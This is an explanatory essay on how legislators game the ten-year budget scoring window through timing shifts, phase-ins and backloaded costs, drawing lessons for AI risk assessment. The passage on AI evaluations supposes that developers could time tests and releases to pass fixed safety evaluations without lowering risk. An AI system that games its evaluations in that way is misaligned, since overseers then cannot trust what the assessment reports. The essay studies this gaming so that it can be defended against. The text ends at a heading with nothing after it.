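# Gaming fixed evaluation horizons in budget scoring, and what it implies for AI risk assessment

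## How bills are scored and what AI evaluations fix in advance

In United States budgeting, a score is the official estimate of how a bill would change federal spending, revenue and deficits. For most tax and spending bills, the estimate covers ten years, a period called the budget window. Several congressional rules depend on a bill's cost during and after that window. Legislators have repeatedly drafted bills to look cheap inside the window while the real cost stayed the same or grew. AI developers now work under laws and company policies that also fix in advance when a model will be assessed and what the assessment will count, so they may have reason to game those assessments in the same way.

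### Who keeps the score

Three bodies do most of the scoring. Congress created the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) under a 1974 budget law so that it would no longer depend on the White House for its figures. The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, it produces 600 to 800 of these estimates a year, plus about 400 for uncontroversial bills that the House handles under a quicker procedure. For tax bills, CBO uses the official estimates from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which has members from both chambers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, scores laws after Congress has passed them. OMB's *Overview of Scoring Legislation* (2025) defines scoring as estimating how a bill would change government spending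 and collections, compared with what would happen without it. OMB scores an enacted law once for enforcement purposes and does not revise the score, even if the law turns out to cost twice as much.

CBO calls its estimates advisory, and formally they are, because the House and Senate budget committees enforce the rules and can use or disregard CBO's figure. But members often refuse to vote until they have seen it. The law professor and former Treasury official Natasha Sarin, in *Broken Budgeting* (2025), quotes a congressional drafter's remark that in tax and spending programs "you live and die by the score." The remark comes from a survey of 137 drafters in Bressman and Gluck's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2014). Some drafters in the survey start from a target number and work back to "retrofit the policy to the score."

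Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who directed CBO from 2003 to 2005, says in the Statecraft interview *How to Forecast the American Budget* that congressional leaders who claim to be waiting for a score often just lack the votes. But he adds that under some fast-track procedures, a bill cannot come to a vote without the right score.

Congress's budget resolutions require a score to be a single dollar figure rather than a range, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities* explains. CBO put the Biden administration's preschool plan at $109 billion over a decade, a figure that depended on which states would join and how many parents would enroll their children. Holtz-Eakin once published a ten-year deficit projection with a 95 percent confidence interval around it. The interval filled the page, and the chairman of the House Budget Committee told him never to publish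 such a thing again. Holtz-Eakin calls the tenth year of a projection "worthless" and says the main purpose of a score is to rank bills, so that Congress does not conclude that proposal C costs more than proposal A when it costs less.

### The window and the rules that depend on it

Analysts score a bill against a baseline, which is CBO's projection of spending and revenue if current laws generally stay in place. CBO offers the baseline as a benchmark rather than a prediction. A different baseline gives the same bill a different score, which is why senators fought over the choice in 2025. CBO also scores each bill as written, without guessing whether a later Congress will extend, amend or repeal it.

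A bill's score is its total cost over a ten-year window, c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀, where cₙ is the cost in year n. The estimators use nominal dollars, so a dollar of revenue lost in year ten counts as much as one lost in year one, but losses after year ten don't count at all. A permanent tax cut that costs $10 billion a year from the first day of the window therefore has a score of $100 billion, even though it will cost $300 billion over thirty years.

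The ten-year window is a fairly recent convention. The 1974 law asked CBO for five-year estimates, and CBO moved to ten-year scoring after 1996. Budget resolutions, in which Congress sets its fiscal targets, normally covered one year in the 1970s, three in the 1980s and most often five from the 1990s, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The law now requires them to cover at least five years.

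Robert McClelland, in *Why We Should Stick With A 10-Year Budget Window*, gives the case for stopping there. McClelland worked at CBO for many years, and his argument is about uncertainty. Five years out, the 90 percent confidence range around CBO's deficit projection is already plus or minus 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). A crude extension to twenty years makes it plus or minus 17 percent, a band 34 points wide in a country whose whole federal budget is about 20 percent of GDP. Too short a window has the opposite defect, since sponsors can shift more of the cost past its end, and the economist Alan Auerbach looks for the best compromise in *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control*. (Annual appropriations, the money that Congress votes each year to run the agencies, fall outside the ten-year scheme. OMB scores them for the current year and the budget year only.)

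The window matters more because the Senate's fast-track procedure, reconciliation, depends on it. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. A reconciliation bill, which carries out instructions in a budget resolution, needs only a simple majority because the law limits debate on it to 20 hours. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process*, Congress has considered 29 of these bills since 1980, and 24 have become law. The 24 include the big tax laws of 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2025.

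Committees soon began adding unrelated business to reconciliation bills, and the Senate responded in 1986 with the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out the rule's six tests for matter that does not belong in such a bill. Under one test, a provision fails if it loses money in any year after the window and the part of the bill that contains it, taken as a whole, adds to that year's deficit. The $10 billion tax cut, on its own, fails in year eleven. CBO does not usually give figures that far out, though it may state whether a committee's part of the bill would raise later deficits. The rule is enforced only if a senator objects. If the presiding officer agrees with the objection, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds, unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. Sponsors can avoid the objection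 by finding an offset or adding an expiry date.

Pay-as-you-go rules, or PAYGO, apply to a running total, not to each bill. Congress adopted them in 1990, let them lapse in 2002 and restored them in a 2010 law. Under that law, new tax cuts and new mandatory spending (spending under permanent laws, such as Medicare benefits) must not, taken together, add to projected deficits. OMB keeps two scorecards, one that averages the cost of new laws over five years and one that averages it over ten. The $10 billion tax cut goes onto both at $10 billion a year. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), laws that cost $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten go onto the first scorecard at $2 billion a year and the second at $4 billion a year. If either scorecard shows a net cost for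 the budget year when the session ends, the president must order across-the-board cuts in mandatory programs, though Congress has so far always passed legislation to avoid them.

### What counts as a design-around

In 1993, Sarin recounts, CBO director Robert Reischauer told a House subcommittee that sponsors would find it easier to push their costs beyond the original five-year PAYGO window as its end came closer. Pushing a cost past the window is one kind of design-around, a lawful change to a bill, product or schedule made to get a better result from a rule without reducing what the rule exists to limit.

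Suppose the sponsors of the $10 billion-a-year tax cut have to bring its score down to $90 billion. They can shrink the cut to $9 billion a year, which lowers the score because it lowers the cost. Or, if taxpayers get the money as a yearly refund, the sponsors can have the Treasury send the tenth year's refunds a few days late, after the fiscal year has closed. This also lowers the score by $10 billion, but taxpayers receive the same money as under the original cut. Only the late refund is a design-around, but a drafter who did either would have retrofitted the policy to the score. The survey by Bressman and Gluck is therefore good evidence of the pressure on drafters, but little evidence of how often they respond with design-arounds.

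A design-around requires no deception. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Playing By the (Budget) Rules* (2018) lists 20 types of budget gimmick and calls gimmicks "legal workarounds" to budget rules and norms. In 2003, when CBO was estimating the cost of a Medicare drug benefit, pharmaceutical companies showed it their confidential development plans. A company that had falsified its plans would have deceived CBO. The sponsors of the late refund do not deceive it, because the date is in the text of the bill and CBO reports the correct figure under its rules.

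It is not a forecasting error either. CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes and can miss on either side, because the economy changes unexpectedly or more people claim a benefit than expected. Better forecasting would shrink those misses, but an estimator who foresaw the late refund perfectly would still have to score the bill at $90 billion.

Deliberately optimistic assumptions are harder to classify. The president's budget for fiscal 2019 assumed growth of roughly 3 percent a year when most forecasters expected closer to 2, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimated that this lowered the budget's projected debt by almost $3 trillion. The committee reasonably counts this as a gimmick but lists it separately from manipulation of the window. It is not a design-around in the sense used here, because it changes only the forecast and not the policy.

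Some policies have a good reason for their timing. Congress passed the Medicare drug benefit in 2003, and it began in 2006. Holtz-Eakin attributes the gap to setup work, since insurers had to create a kind of policy that did not exist and someone had to settle how to handle claims and reimbursements. The delay also lowered the score by leaving the opening years of the window with almost no benefit cost, so an outsider could not tell from the score alone whether the delay was practical or tactical. A fair test is whether the sponsors would have picked the same date if the window had ended in another year. Answering that usually takes evidence of motive, such as drafts, statements or a suspicious pattern of dates. Without such evidence, one can say only that a rule leaves room for a design-around.

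### What AI evaluations fix in advance

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a hundred computer-security problems and count how many it solves, or make dangerous requests and record how often it helps. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. Some laws identify them by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. An evaluation horizon is the period whose effects an assessment counts, which is ten years for a tax bill. It is unrelated to a model's task time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

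A safety framework is a developer's published rules for how it will test its models and what it will do at given levels of risk. For example, a framework might commit the developer to test each new model's ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back a model that does too well until stronger safeguards are ready. Developers usually write their own frameworks and often run the tests too. Congress also writes its own budget rules, but it leaves the scoring to nonpartisan staff.

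Laws and frameworks of this sort fix three things before anyone tests a model. They set a date or period for assessment, such as before release or every few months. They set a number, such as a compute threshold or a test result. They also list the steps a developer must take, such as which tests to run and what to publish. The rough counterparts in budget law are the ten-year window, the zero balance on a PAYGO scorecard and the six tests of the Byrd rule. The likeness may be limited, because anyone can roughly estimate a tax cut's later costs from its text, but nobody can estimate a model's later risks that way. Still, a developer who knows the date, the number and the list can plan around them as a drafter can, and might arrange models, tests and release schedules to satisfy the rule without reducing the risk, as legislators have done with the cost of bills.

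## Timing shifts across the edge of the window

The simplest way to game a fixed window is a timing shift, which changes the date of a payment or receipt so that it falls in another fiscal year and changes little else. The federal fiscal year ends on September 30, so moving a date by a few days can be enough.

Suppose companies owe the government a $3 billion fee every October 15. A ten-year window that opens on October 1 contains ten of these payments, and the eleventh falls two weeks after the window closes. If a bill moves that payment a month earlier, to September 15, the window contains eleven payments and the bill's score improves by $3 billion. Year eleven then has no payment, but the score doesn't cover that year. The government's real gain is a month's interest on the fee, or about $7.5 million if it borrows at 3 percent a year.

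Spending works the other way round, since delaying a payment takes it out of the window, as with the late tax refunds described earlier. In both cases, the ten-year total changes only if the money crosses the window's last day, so moving a payment from year five to year four doesn't affect it.

### Large companies' payments for summer 2012

Corporations pay their income tax in four estimated installments. For a company that uses the calendar year, these are due in April, June, September and December, so the federal fiscal year ends between the third and the fourth. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of the Revenue Provision of H.R. 3375* (2007) explains that by September 2007, the law required corporations with at least $1 billion in assets to pay 114.75 percent of the installment due in the summer of 2012. The next installment would be reduced to match. A company that owed $100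 million in September and $100 million in December would instead pay $114.75 million and then $85.25 million, with no change in its total tax for the year.

Congress had built up that percentage over several bills. One of them, in May 2007, combined a higher minimum wage with tax breaks for small businesses. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2007) estimated that the larger installment would raise revenue by $4.955 billion in fiscal 2012 and reduce it by the same amount in fiscal 2013. The shift therefore added nothing over the ten-year window, which ran from 2007 to 2017, but counted as a gain of $4.955 billion over the five-year window, which covered 2007 and the next five years. Over that shorter window, the committee estimated that the whole package would raise $71 million. Without the shift, it would have lost about $4.9 billion.

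Sponsors could adjust the percentage to fit each bill. The September 2007 proposal would have raised it by a quarter of a point, to 115 percent, alongside a three-month extension of aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The legal notes in Counsel Stack's *Failure by corporation to pay estimated income tax* list every later change. By June 2008, these changes had raised the figure to 124.25 percent. Congress had used the 2012 installment to help pay for a series of bills, but in July 2008 it set the installment back to 100 percent, and no company ever paid the extra amount.

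The law that canceled the 2012 increase also raised the summer 2013 installment by 16.75 percentage points. The five-year window now ended in 2013, a year later than before, so the old shift lay wholly inside it. Canceling that shift did not change the five-year total, while the new one added revenue in the window's last year. In July 2009, the Corporate Estimated Tax Shift Act canceled the 2013 shift and started one for 2014. Congress added another for 2015 in March 2010. By the end of that year, large companies were due to pay 174.25 percent of their summer 2014 installment and 163.75 percent of the one for 2015.

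This is strong evidence of motive, because a tax administrator might have a reason to want money in September rather than December, but not one that moves forward a year each time the window does. The drafters also didn't hide what they were doing. The tax blog 21st Century Taxation (2010) reproduced bill text from that summer with the heading "Shift From 2016 to 2015."

Congress repealed the outstanding shifts in February 2012. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Estimates H.R. 3630 Conference Report Would Cost $93.2 Billion* (2012) shows that the repeal took $29 billion out of fiscal 2014 and put $30.2 billion into fiscal 2016, with smaller movements in other years. Repeal was easy because none of the shifts now crossed the end of either budget window, so the net cost was zero over both 2012–17 and 2012–22. Six months later Congress enacted a new, small shift for the summer of 2017,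 the last year of the new five-year window. In 2015 it enacted another for the summer of 2020, which it repealed in 2018.

### The 2015 budget deal

In the fall of 2015, congressional leaders and President Obama agreed to raise the limits on annual appropriations for two years and to cover the cost with savings over ten years. Two of those savings came from timing shifts at the end of the ten-year window, which closed on September 30, 2025.

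One involved the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal agency that insures private pensions. Employers pay it yearly premiums, due in mid-October for calendar-year plans. The deal moved the 2025 date to mid-September. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget puts the resulting gain at $2.6 billion, all of which would disappear within weeks, in fiscal 2026. In the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimate of Budgetary Effects of the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015* (2015), the spending reductions from the bill's pension provisions jump from $425 million in 2024 to almost $3.3 billion in 2025. In its own summary, reprinted in Restuccia's *Counsel Report on the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015* (2018), the House Budget Committee called the policy reason for the new date "unclear" and suggested that the change might be a gimmick.

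The other shift involved Medicare, where automatic cuts were already reducing payments by 2 percent a year. The deal extended these cuts through 2025. The 2025 cuts would normally have applied from February 2025 to January 2026, leaving four months of savings outside the window. Congress instead made all of that year's cuts in the first six months, which added about $5 billion to the savings inside the window.

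Congress had done this before. A 2013 budget deal set the cut at 2.9 percent for the first half of 2023 and 1.11 percent for the second. A 2014 law then set it at 4 percent for the first half of 2024 and zero for the second. The 2015 deal returned both years to a flat 2 percent and bunched the 2025 cuts instead. As with the tax installments, Congress undid the old shifts once they were inside the window and made a new one at its edge.

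House Budget Committee Democrats (2015) said the agreement's savings more than covered its cost. Under the scoring rules they were narrowly right, by $1.5 billion over ten years according to the House Budget Committee summary. The two timing shifts supplied about $7.6 billion of the savings, so without them the deal would have added roughly $6 billion to deficits.

### Pension smoothing

Pension smoothing spreads its gains and losses over many years. Companies must put enough money into their pension funds to cover what they have promised workers, and the amount depends on an assumed interest rate. If Congress lets them assume a higher rate, the promises look cheaper today and the required contributions fall. Contributions are tax-deductible, so companies that contribute less pay more tax. Later they have to make up the missing contributions, and their tax payments fall.

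Congress used this method in 2012, 2014 and 2015. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, the 2014 version raised $19 billion in its first seven years and lost almost $13 billion in the next four. Congress spent the net gain of $6.4 billion on highways. The committee expected at least another $7 billion of losses after the window, enough to cancel the gain.

Earlier in 2014, Senate Democrats had proposed smoothing to pay for unemployment benefits, in a bill that failed to get 60 votes. Roll Call's *For Budgeting, Tough Accounting for ‘Gimmicks’* reports that the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities both attacked the idea. Scott Lilly of the liberal Center for American Progress cautioned that whether something is a gimmick often depends on who is judging. Ed Lorenzen of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget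 offered a firmer test, saying that most gimmicks are provisions no one would consider if they did not help meet a budget rule.

Smoothing is less clear-cut by that test than the new premium date. It leaves pension funds with less money for years, which is a real change for workers and for the agency that insures their pensions. A sponsor could defend it as relief for employers, but the revenue is still temporary, and the ten-year score counts the early gains without all of the later losses.

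### The broad rule of 1987

Congress first wrote a rule against timing shifts when they were an easier way to game the budget. The 1985 deficit law, Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, set a target for each year's deficit, so moving a payment across any September 30, the last day of the fiscal year, could help meet a target. *Shifts From One Year to Another*, a section of a Senate guide to budget law that Budget Counsel has republished, includes a *Washington Post* editorial on the classic case. Many federal employees were due a paycheck in the first week of October 1989. Paying them on Friday, September 29, as the Defense Department was already doing, moved the cost from fiscal 1990 to fiscal 1989, whose deficit had stopped attracting attention.

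By then a rule against such savings had been on the books for almost two years. Section 202 of a 1987 deficit law told scorekeepers not to count a deficit reduction from any law or regulation that moved spending or receipts from one fiscal year to an adjacent one. It covered movement in either direction. It had exceptions for a shift that

- was a necessary but secondary result of a significant policy change,
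- provided for contingencies, or
- achieved savings through changes in program requirements or greater efficiency.

The rule was weak because a shift was exempt if the law making it stated that one of the exceptions applied, so drafters could exempt their own bills. One 1987 law declared that all the amendments in one of its titles counted as an exemption. Congress also claimed exceptions for Medicare payment schedules, NASA research and farm payments. The Senate guide concludes that many of these shifts clearly fell outside the intended exceptions. It also notes that a senator with a genuine reform who had never heard of section 202 would leave out the necessary words and lose credit for the savings.

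The Senate's original version had no such clause. It would have based the decision on the budget committees' estimates, and counted a shift only to the extent that it lowered the two years' combined deficit by at least $100 million. House negotiators insisted on letting Congress write an exception into each law. Congress repealed section 202 in 1990, when it adopted the first PAYGO rules.

### The narrow rule of 2010

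The *Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010*, which the Congressional Budget Office (2025) was still applying in August 2025, has a much narrower rule. Its scorecards average costs over five and ten years, so a shift between years changes an average only if it crosses the end of that period. The act defines a timing shift as a delay of mandatory spending from the "ninth outyear" to the tenth, or an acceleration of revenue from the tenth to the ninth. An outyear is any year after the budget year, and the ten-year window covers the budget year and nine outyears, so the tenth outyear is the first year outside it. Scorekeepers ignore a shift that fits the definition.

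But the act has two scorecards, and this definition doesn't cover shifts across the end of the five-year one, which ended with fiscal 2015. In September 2010, seven months after passing the act, Congress raised the summer 2015 tax installment by 36 percentage points in a small-business law. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Estimated Revenue Effects of the Revenue Provisions Contained in Title II* (2010), a preliminary score of that bill, also totals its effects over two periods, 2010–15 and 2010–20.

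The 2015 shifts crossed the protected boundary, from fiscal 2026 into fiscal 2025. They still counted because the act's definition excludes only delayed spending and accelerated revenue. The government records pension insurance premiums as negative spending, and CBO's estimate lists them that way, so collecting them early is neither. The Medicare change did not delay any particular payment. It would pay doctors and hospitals less for care in the spring and more for care in the fall. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget describes this gap in the definition as the freedom to move spending cuts from year eleven to year ten. The House had also waived all points of order against taking up the deal, so no member could have used one to block it there.

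The table shows how each rule would have treated these cases if that rule had been in force, assuming that no bill claimed an exception under the 1987 rule.

| Shift | 1987 rule | 2010 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax, fiscal 2013 to 2012 | Excludes it | Allows it, because it crosses the five-year edge |
| Pension premiums, fiscal 2026 to 2025 | Excludes it | Allows it, because premiums count as negative spending |
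| Medicare cuts, fiscal 2026 to 2025 | Probably excludes it | Allows it, because no payment changes date |
| Pension smoothing, 2014 | Allows it, because the effects span many years | Allows it, for the same reason |
| A mandatory benefit delayed from year ten to year eleven | Excludes it | Excludes it |

The narrow rule looks useless on this record, but it may have discouraged people from proposing simple shifts at the ten-year edge, which would then never have appeared in a law. The tax installments are weak evidence of such an effect, because Congress aimed them at the five-year edge both before and after 2010.

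### Sparing changes with a real purpose

A broad rule can still let Congress change a date for a good reason. The 1987 and 2010 rules allow new due dates and only withhold credit for the savings. If the pension insurer needed its premiums in September to suit a new billing system, Congress could move the date and accept a score of zero.

A reform that both shifts money and saves some is a harder case. Suppose a bill delays $3 billion of payments from one year to the next, and simpler paperwork lowers the two-year total by $200 million. Under the 1987 rule, the sponsors would get credit for both the delay and the savings if the bill included the right words, and for neither if it didn't. The Senate's draft would have credited them with only the $200 million. It would have given no credit for the 2012 tax installment, which added and subtracted the same $4.955 billion. Its $100 million minimum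 would have excluded some small but real savings, which seems a minor drawback.

A two-year test still misses pension smoothing. To catch it, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget suggests excluding savings from any provision that would significantly raise deficits after the window. This requires estimates for later years, which CBO does not usually publish. The Senate's separate rule against adding more than $5 billion to later deficits would miss a shift as small as the premium change.

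The committee also recommends extending the 2010 definition to spending cuts that move from year eleven to year ten, which would cover the method used in 2015. The Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law's *Timing Shifts* records that Congress's budget resolution for fiscal 2018 instead defined timing shifts, in a section on cost estimates for major bills, to include movements between any two adjacent years. That wording would cover the corporate tax installments, but it again lists only delayed spending and accelerated revenue, so sponsors could still argue that an early insurance premium is neither.

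## Phase-ins and backloaded costs

A phase-in makes a policy start small and reach its full size years later, whereas a timing shift only moves money that the government would pay or collect anyway. Suppose the $10 billion-a-year tax cut starts at $1 billion and grows by $1 billion a year until the tenth year. Its score is 1 + 2 + … + 10, or $55 billion, although from the tenth year on it costs as much as a tax cut that started at full size.

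| Cost of the tax cut | Starts in full | Phased in over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | $50 billion | $15 billion |
| Years 6–10 | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| Ten-year score | $100 billion | $55 billion |
| Year 10 alone | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Years 11–20 | $100 billion | $100 billion |

The phase-in also makes the cut look smaller on the PAYGO scorecards. The cut counts as $3 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $5.5 billion a year on the ten-year one, instead of $10 billion a year on both.

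Sponsors backload a cost when they leave most of it until late in the window or afterwards. They can do this by phasing in a program, by collecting its income before it pays any benefits, or by pairing a cost that grows quickly with savings that grow slowly.

Unlike the late tax refund, a phase-in saves the government money, because taxpayers go without $45 billion they would otherwise have received in the first decade. This complies with the budget rules if their only purpose is to limit borrowing over ten years. But the lasting cost is the same, so the phase-in is a design-around if the rules are meant to limit what Congress commits the country to.

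### The 2001 tax law

Congress used phase-ins on a large scale in President George W. Bush's first tax law. A budget resolution had capped the cost of the tax cuts, and the Joint Committee on Taxation (2001) put the cost at $1,348.5 billion for 2001 through 2011 in its final estimate. The yearly cost was projected to roughly double from $91 billion in 2003 to $187 billion in 2010, and to fall in 2011 because most of the law was due to expire at the end of 2010.

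The changes to the estate tax, which applies to large fortunes when their owners die, were especially backloaded. The law cut the top rate in steps to 45 percent in 2007, raised the exempt amount to $3.5 million in 2009 and abolished the tax only for people who died in 2010. Because estates file their returns months after a death, the Treasury did not feel the full effect of abolition until fiscal 2011. The committee estimated that the estate and gift tax provisions would cost $138 billion, with $53.9 billion, or about two-fifths, falling in the last year. Adjusting the 2010 total to include the full effect of abolition puts the yearly cost of the whole law at about $217 billion, or almost $2.2 trillion over ten years.

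Bush had proposed a faster schedule. *2001 Tax Cut*, a Congressional Research Service report by Brumbaugh, Gravelle and colleagues (2002), estimates that his estate tax plan would have cost $305.9 billion over the decade, including $78.9 billion in 2011. The final version therefore cost 45 percent as much as his over the decade but 68 percent as much in the last year. Part of the remaining difference was in policy rather than timing, since Congress kept the gift tax, which Bush would have abolished.

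Other provisions followed the same pattern. Congress repealed two limits on the deductions and exemptions of high-income households, but the repeal began only in 2006 and finished in 2010. The Joint Committee estimated that it would cost nothing for the first five years, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $9.4 billion in 2010. Congress also raised the child tax credit from $500 to $1,000, but scheduled the full amount for 2010.

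There is good evidence that sponsors chose this schedule to improve the law's budget score. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget finds little justification in tax policy for any of the law's phase-ins. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Four Timing Gimmicks That Could Disguise Fiscally Irresponsible Individual Tax Reform* quotes Bill Thomas, then chairman of the House tax-writing committee, as saying that devices such as the phase-ins and expiry dates let Congress put "a pound and a half of sugar into a one-pound bag." The tax authorities also did not need nine years to prepare. To stimulate the economy at once, Congress used the same law to create a new 10 percent tax bracket and apply it retroactively to the start of 2001.

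### CLASS: premiums first, benefits later

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, included a voluntary federal insurance program for long-term care called Community Living Assistance Services and Supports, or CLASS. Workers would pay monthly premiums and receive at least $50 a day if they later needed help with activities such as dressing, bathing and eating. They would generally have to pay for five years before they could claim benefits.

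A ten-year window that opened in 2010 therefore contained nine years of premiums and four years of benefits. For the Senate's version, the Congressional Budget Office (2009) expected $87.6 billion in premiums and $14.1 billion in benefits by 2019. After counting administrative costs and some savings in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, CBO estimated that CLASS would reduce deficits by $72 billion. The projected yearly reduction was already shrinking, from $11.2 billion in 2015 to $6.8 billion in 2019. CBO expected a smaller saving in the second decade and added deficits on the order of tens of billions of dollars in each decade after that.

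The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget puts the CLASS Act's score at $70 billion in savings and treats it as an example of temporary savings used to offset permanent costs. The Washington Examiner's *CBO paves way for the repeal of CLASS Act* reports that CLASS supplied about half of the deficit reduction that Democrats claimed for the whole health law.

CLASS's backloaded costs were easier to justify than the 2001 phase-ins. Any long-term care insurer collects premiums for years before most customers fall ill, invests the money and later pays claims from the premiums and interest. A waiting period also deters people from signing up only once they need care. The law required premiums to cover all benefits, with no taxpayer subsidy, as the Department of Health and Human Services noted in its report on the program.

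Even a solvent fund would have shown a deficit in later decades because of how the budget treats interest. Suppose a worker pays $1,000 in premiums, the fund earns $1,000 in interest on Treasury bonds, and the worker eventually receives $2,000, so the fund breaks even. Because the interest passes from one part of the government to another, scorekeepers leave it out and record $1,000 coming in and $2,000 going out. They also leave out the interest the Treasury saves by borrowing less from the public in the early years. CBO's forecast of later deficits therefore did not prove that the program would fail. The mistake was to count the premiums as money available for other purposes when the government would have to repay them with interest.

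The solvency of CLASS was also in doubt for separate reasons. CBO warned that the program had to accept every eligible applicant and might attract too many people in poor health. In another letter, about an earlier version with lower premiums, the Congressional Budget Office (2009) said that benefits would exceed premiums within a decade after 2019 unless the government cut benefits or raised premiums. Defenders at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities replied that CLASS would have only a small effect on deficits after 2029 and that the health law as a whole would still reduce them.

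In October 2011 the health secretary announced that she saw no viable way to implement the program. Until then its good score had protected it, because the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that repeal would add $86 billion to deficits from 2012 to 2021. After the announcement, CBO planned to leave CLASS out of its next baseline, according to its report *The CLASS Long-Term Care Insurance Program* (2011). Repeal then had a score of zero, and Congress repealed the program in January 2013, before it had collected any premiums.

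### The 2015 Medicare physician payment law

Medicare, the federal health program for older people, once paid doctors under a formula that called for ever deeper cuts. Congress kept postponing the cuts with temporary laws called "doc fixes." When it postponed them a year at a time, it offset the cost 98 percent of the time, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. By April 2015, doctors faced a 21 percent cut. Congress then abolished the formula but offset only part of the cost.

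The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2, Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2015) estimated that the law would increase deficits by $141 billion through 2025. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget calculated that the net cost, including interest, would exceed $500 billion over two decades, because the law's savings would grow much more slowly than the payments to doctors. CBO said that it could not make a precise estimate for the second decade because nobody knew how doctors and hospitals would be organized and paid by then.

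Both sides found support in CBO's analysis. The Daily Signal's news story *CBO* reproduces a post in which Steve Scalise, a House Republican leader, said the bill would save money in both decades "relative to payment freeze." Opponents said it would raise costs after 2025. These claims are compatible because they use different comparisons. The bill was expensive compared with the old formula, which assumed the 21 percent cut, but it cost $0.9 billion less over the first decade than keeping doctors' pay at its current level.

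This is weaker evidence of gaming than the 2001 law. The sponsors did not make the bill look free, and its ten-year cost was public before the vote. Senator Ron Wyden argued that the old formula was the real "budget fakery," since Congress never allowed the savings projected under it to happen. Still, it was hard to tell from the $141 billion figure how quickly the gap would widen.

### When a slow start is justified

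The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget accepts that Congress has many good reasons to phase in a policy. An agency may need time to hire staff and write rules, as one did before the Medicare drug benefit began. A family that bought a house because of a tax deduction needs time to adjust if Congress removes the deduction. Starting small can also reveal mistakes before they become expensive.

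Phase-ins are harder to judge when the stated reason is affordability. A Congress that can spare $1 billion this year and expects to have $10 billion to spare in ten years might sensibly start small, but a Congress that only wants a lower score would write the same schedule. The difference is whether the sponsors have identified where the later money will come from.

That suggests a two-part test to use alongside the earlier question of whether the sponsors would have chosen the same dates under a different window. The first part is whether work or adjustment explains each delay. The second is whether the sponsors would still want the slow start if they had to find savings equal to the policy's yearly cost at full size. Sponsors with a practical reason would, because the extra time would still be useful, while those who only wanted a lower score would have much less reason to wait.

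The 2001 repeal of the limits on deductions fails the first part, since it required no new agency and the affected taxpayers only had to adjust to a lower tax bill. The five-year wait in CLASS passes, but the use of its premiums to offset other spending does not. The 2015 law had no slow start to explain, so the useful question is why its sponsors chose savings that would fall behind.

### Looking past the first decade

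The most direct remedy is to estimate a bill's cost in its second decade. For the phased-in tax cut, the estimate would be $100 billion, the same as for a cut that started in full. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget recommends requiring such estimates by law whenever CBO can make them, and blocking debate on major bills until they are available. Past budget resolutions called for them, but with less force. Scorekeepers could instead publish a steady-state figure, the yearly cost once a policy is fully in effect.

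Estimates for later years can change what legislators write. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that Democrats revised the health law in early 2010 so that CBO would find it reduced deficits in the second decade as well as the first. Senators designed a 2013 immigration bill to meet the same standard. In both cases the sponsors were again fitting policy to a score, but this score was harder to satisfy without real savings.

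Sponsors can still game a second-decade estimate by pushing costs into the third decade, and CLASS would have passed a second-decade test without any deliberate delay. Sponsors can also promise savings that start late and grow. The health law included a tax on expensive employer insurance plans that was to begin in the ninth year of the window. Such a tax improves the second-decade estimate far more than the first, but gives its opponents most of a decade to repeal it. Congress has abandoned late savings before. In a 2013 budget deal, $47 billion of the $85 billion in offsets fell in the last two years of the window, and Congress later repealed one of those offsets, a cut to military pensions.

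An estimate can stop a bill only if there is also a rule that the bill would break. The Senate had such a rule, a point of order (a formal objection that a bill breaks the rules) against adding more than $5 billion to deficits in the decades after the window. It covered ordinary bills as well as reconciliation bills, and waiving it took 60 votes.

The Congressional Record's *Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2015) shows how the rule worked in practice. Senator Jeff Sessions objected that the Medicare bill would raise deficits by more than $5 billion between 2025 and 2034. The Senate waived the rule by 71 votes to 29 and passed the bill by 92 to 8. Earlier that evening, it had enforced its ten-year PAYGO rule against three amendments. One of them, which would have repealed a limit on Medicare's coverage of therapy, got 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed for a waiver.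 Such rules can therefore stop a proposal with a modest majority, but not one that both parties' leaders want.

The rule has other weaknesses. It came from a budget resolution, so a simple majority could remove it in a later one. It also did not apply in the House. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget proposed in 2018 to extend it to the House and write it into law. Even with those changes, sponsors could divide an expensive policy among several bills that each stayed under $5 billion. The rule also requires someone to judge distant costs, which is difficult when CBO gives only their direction and not their amount.

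### Testing the last year

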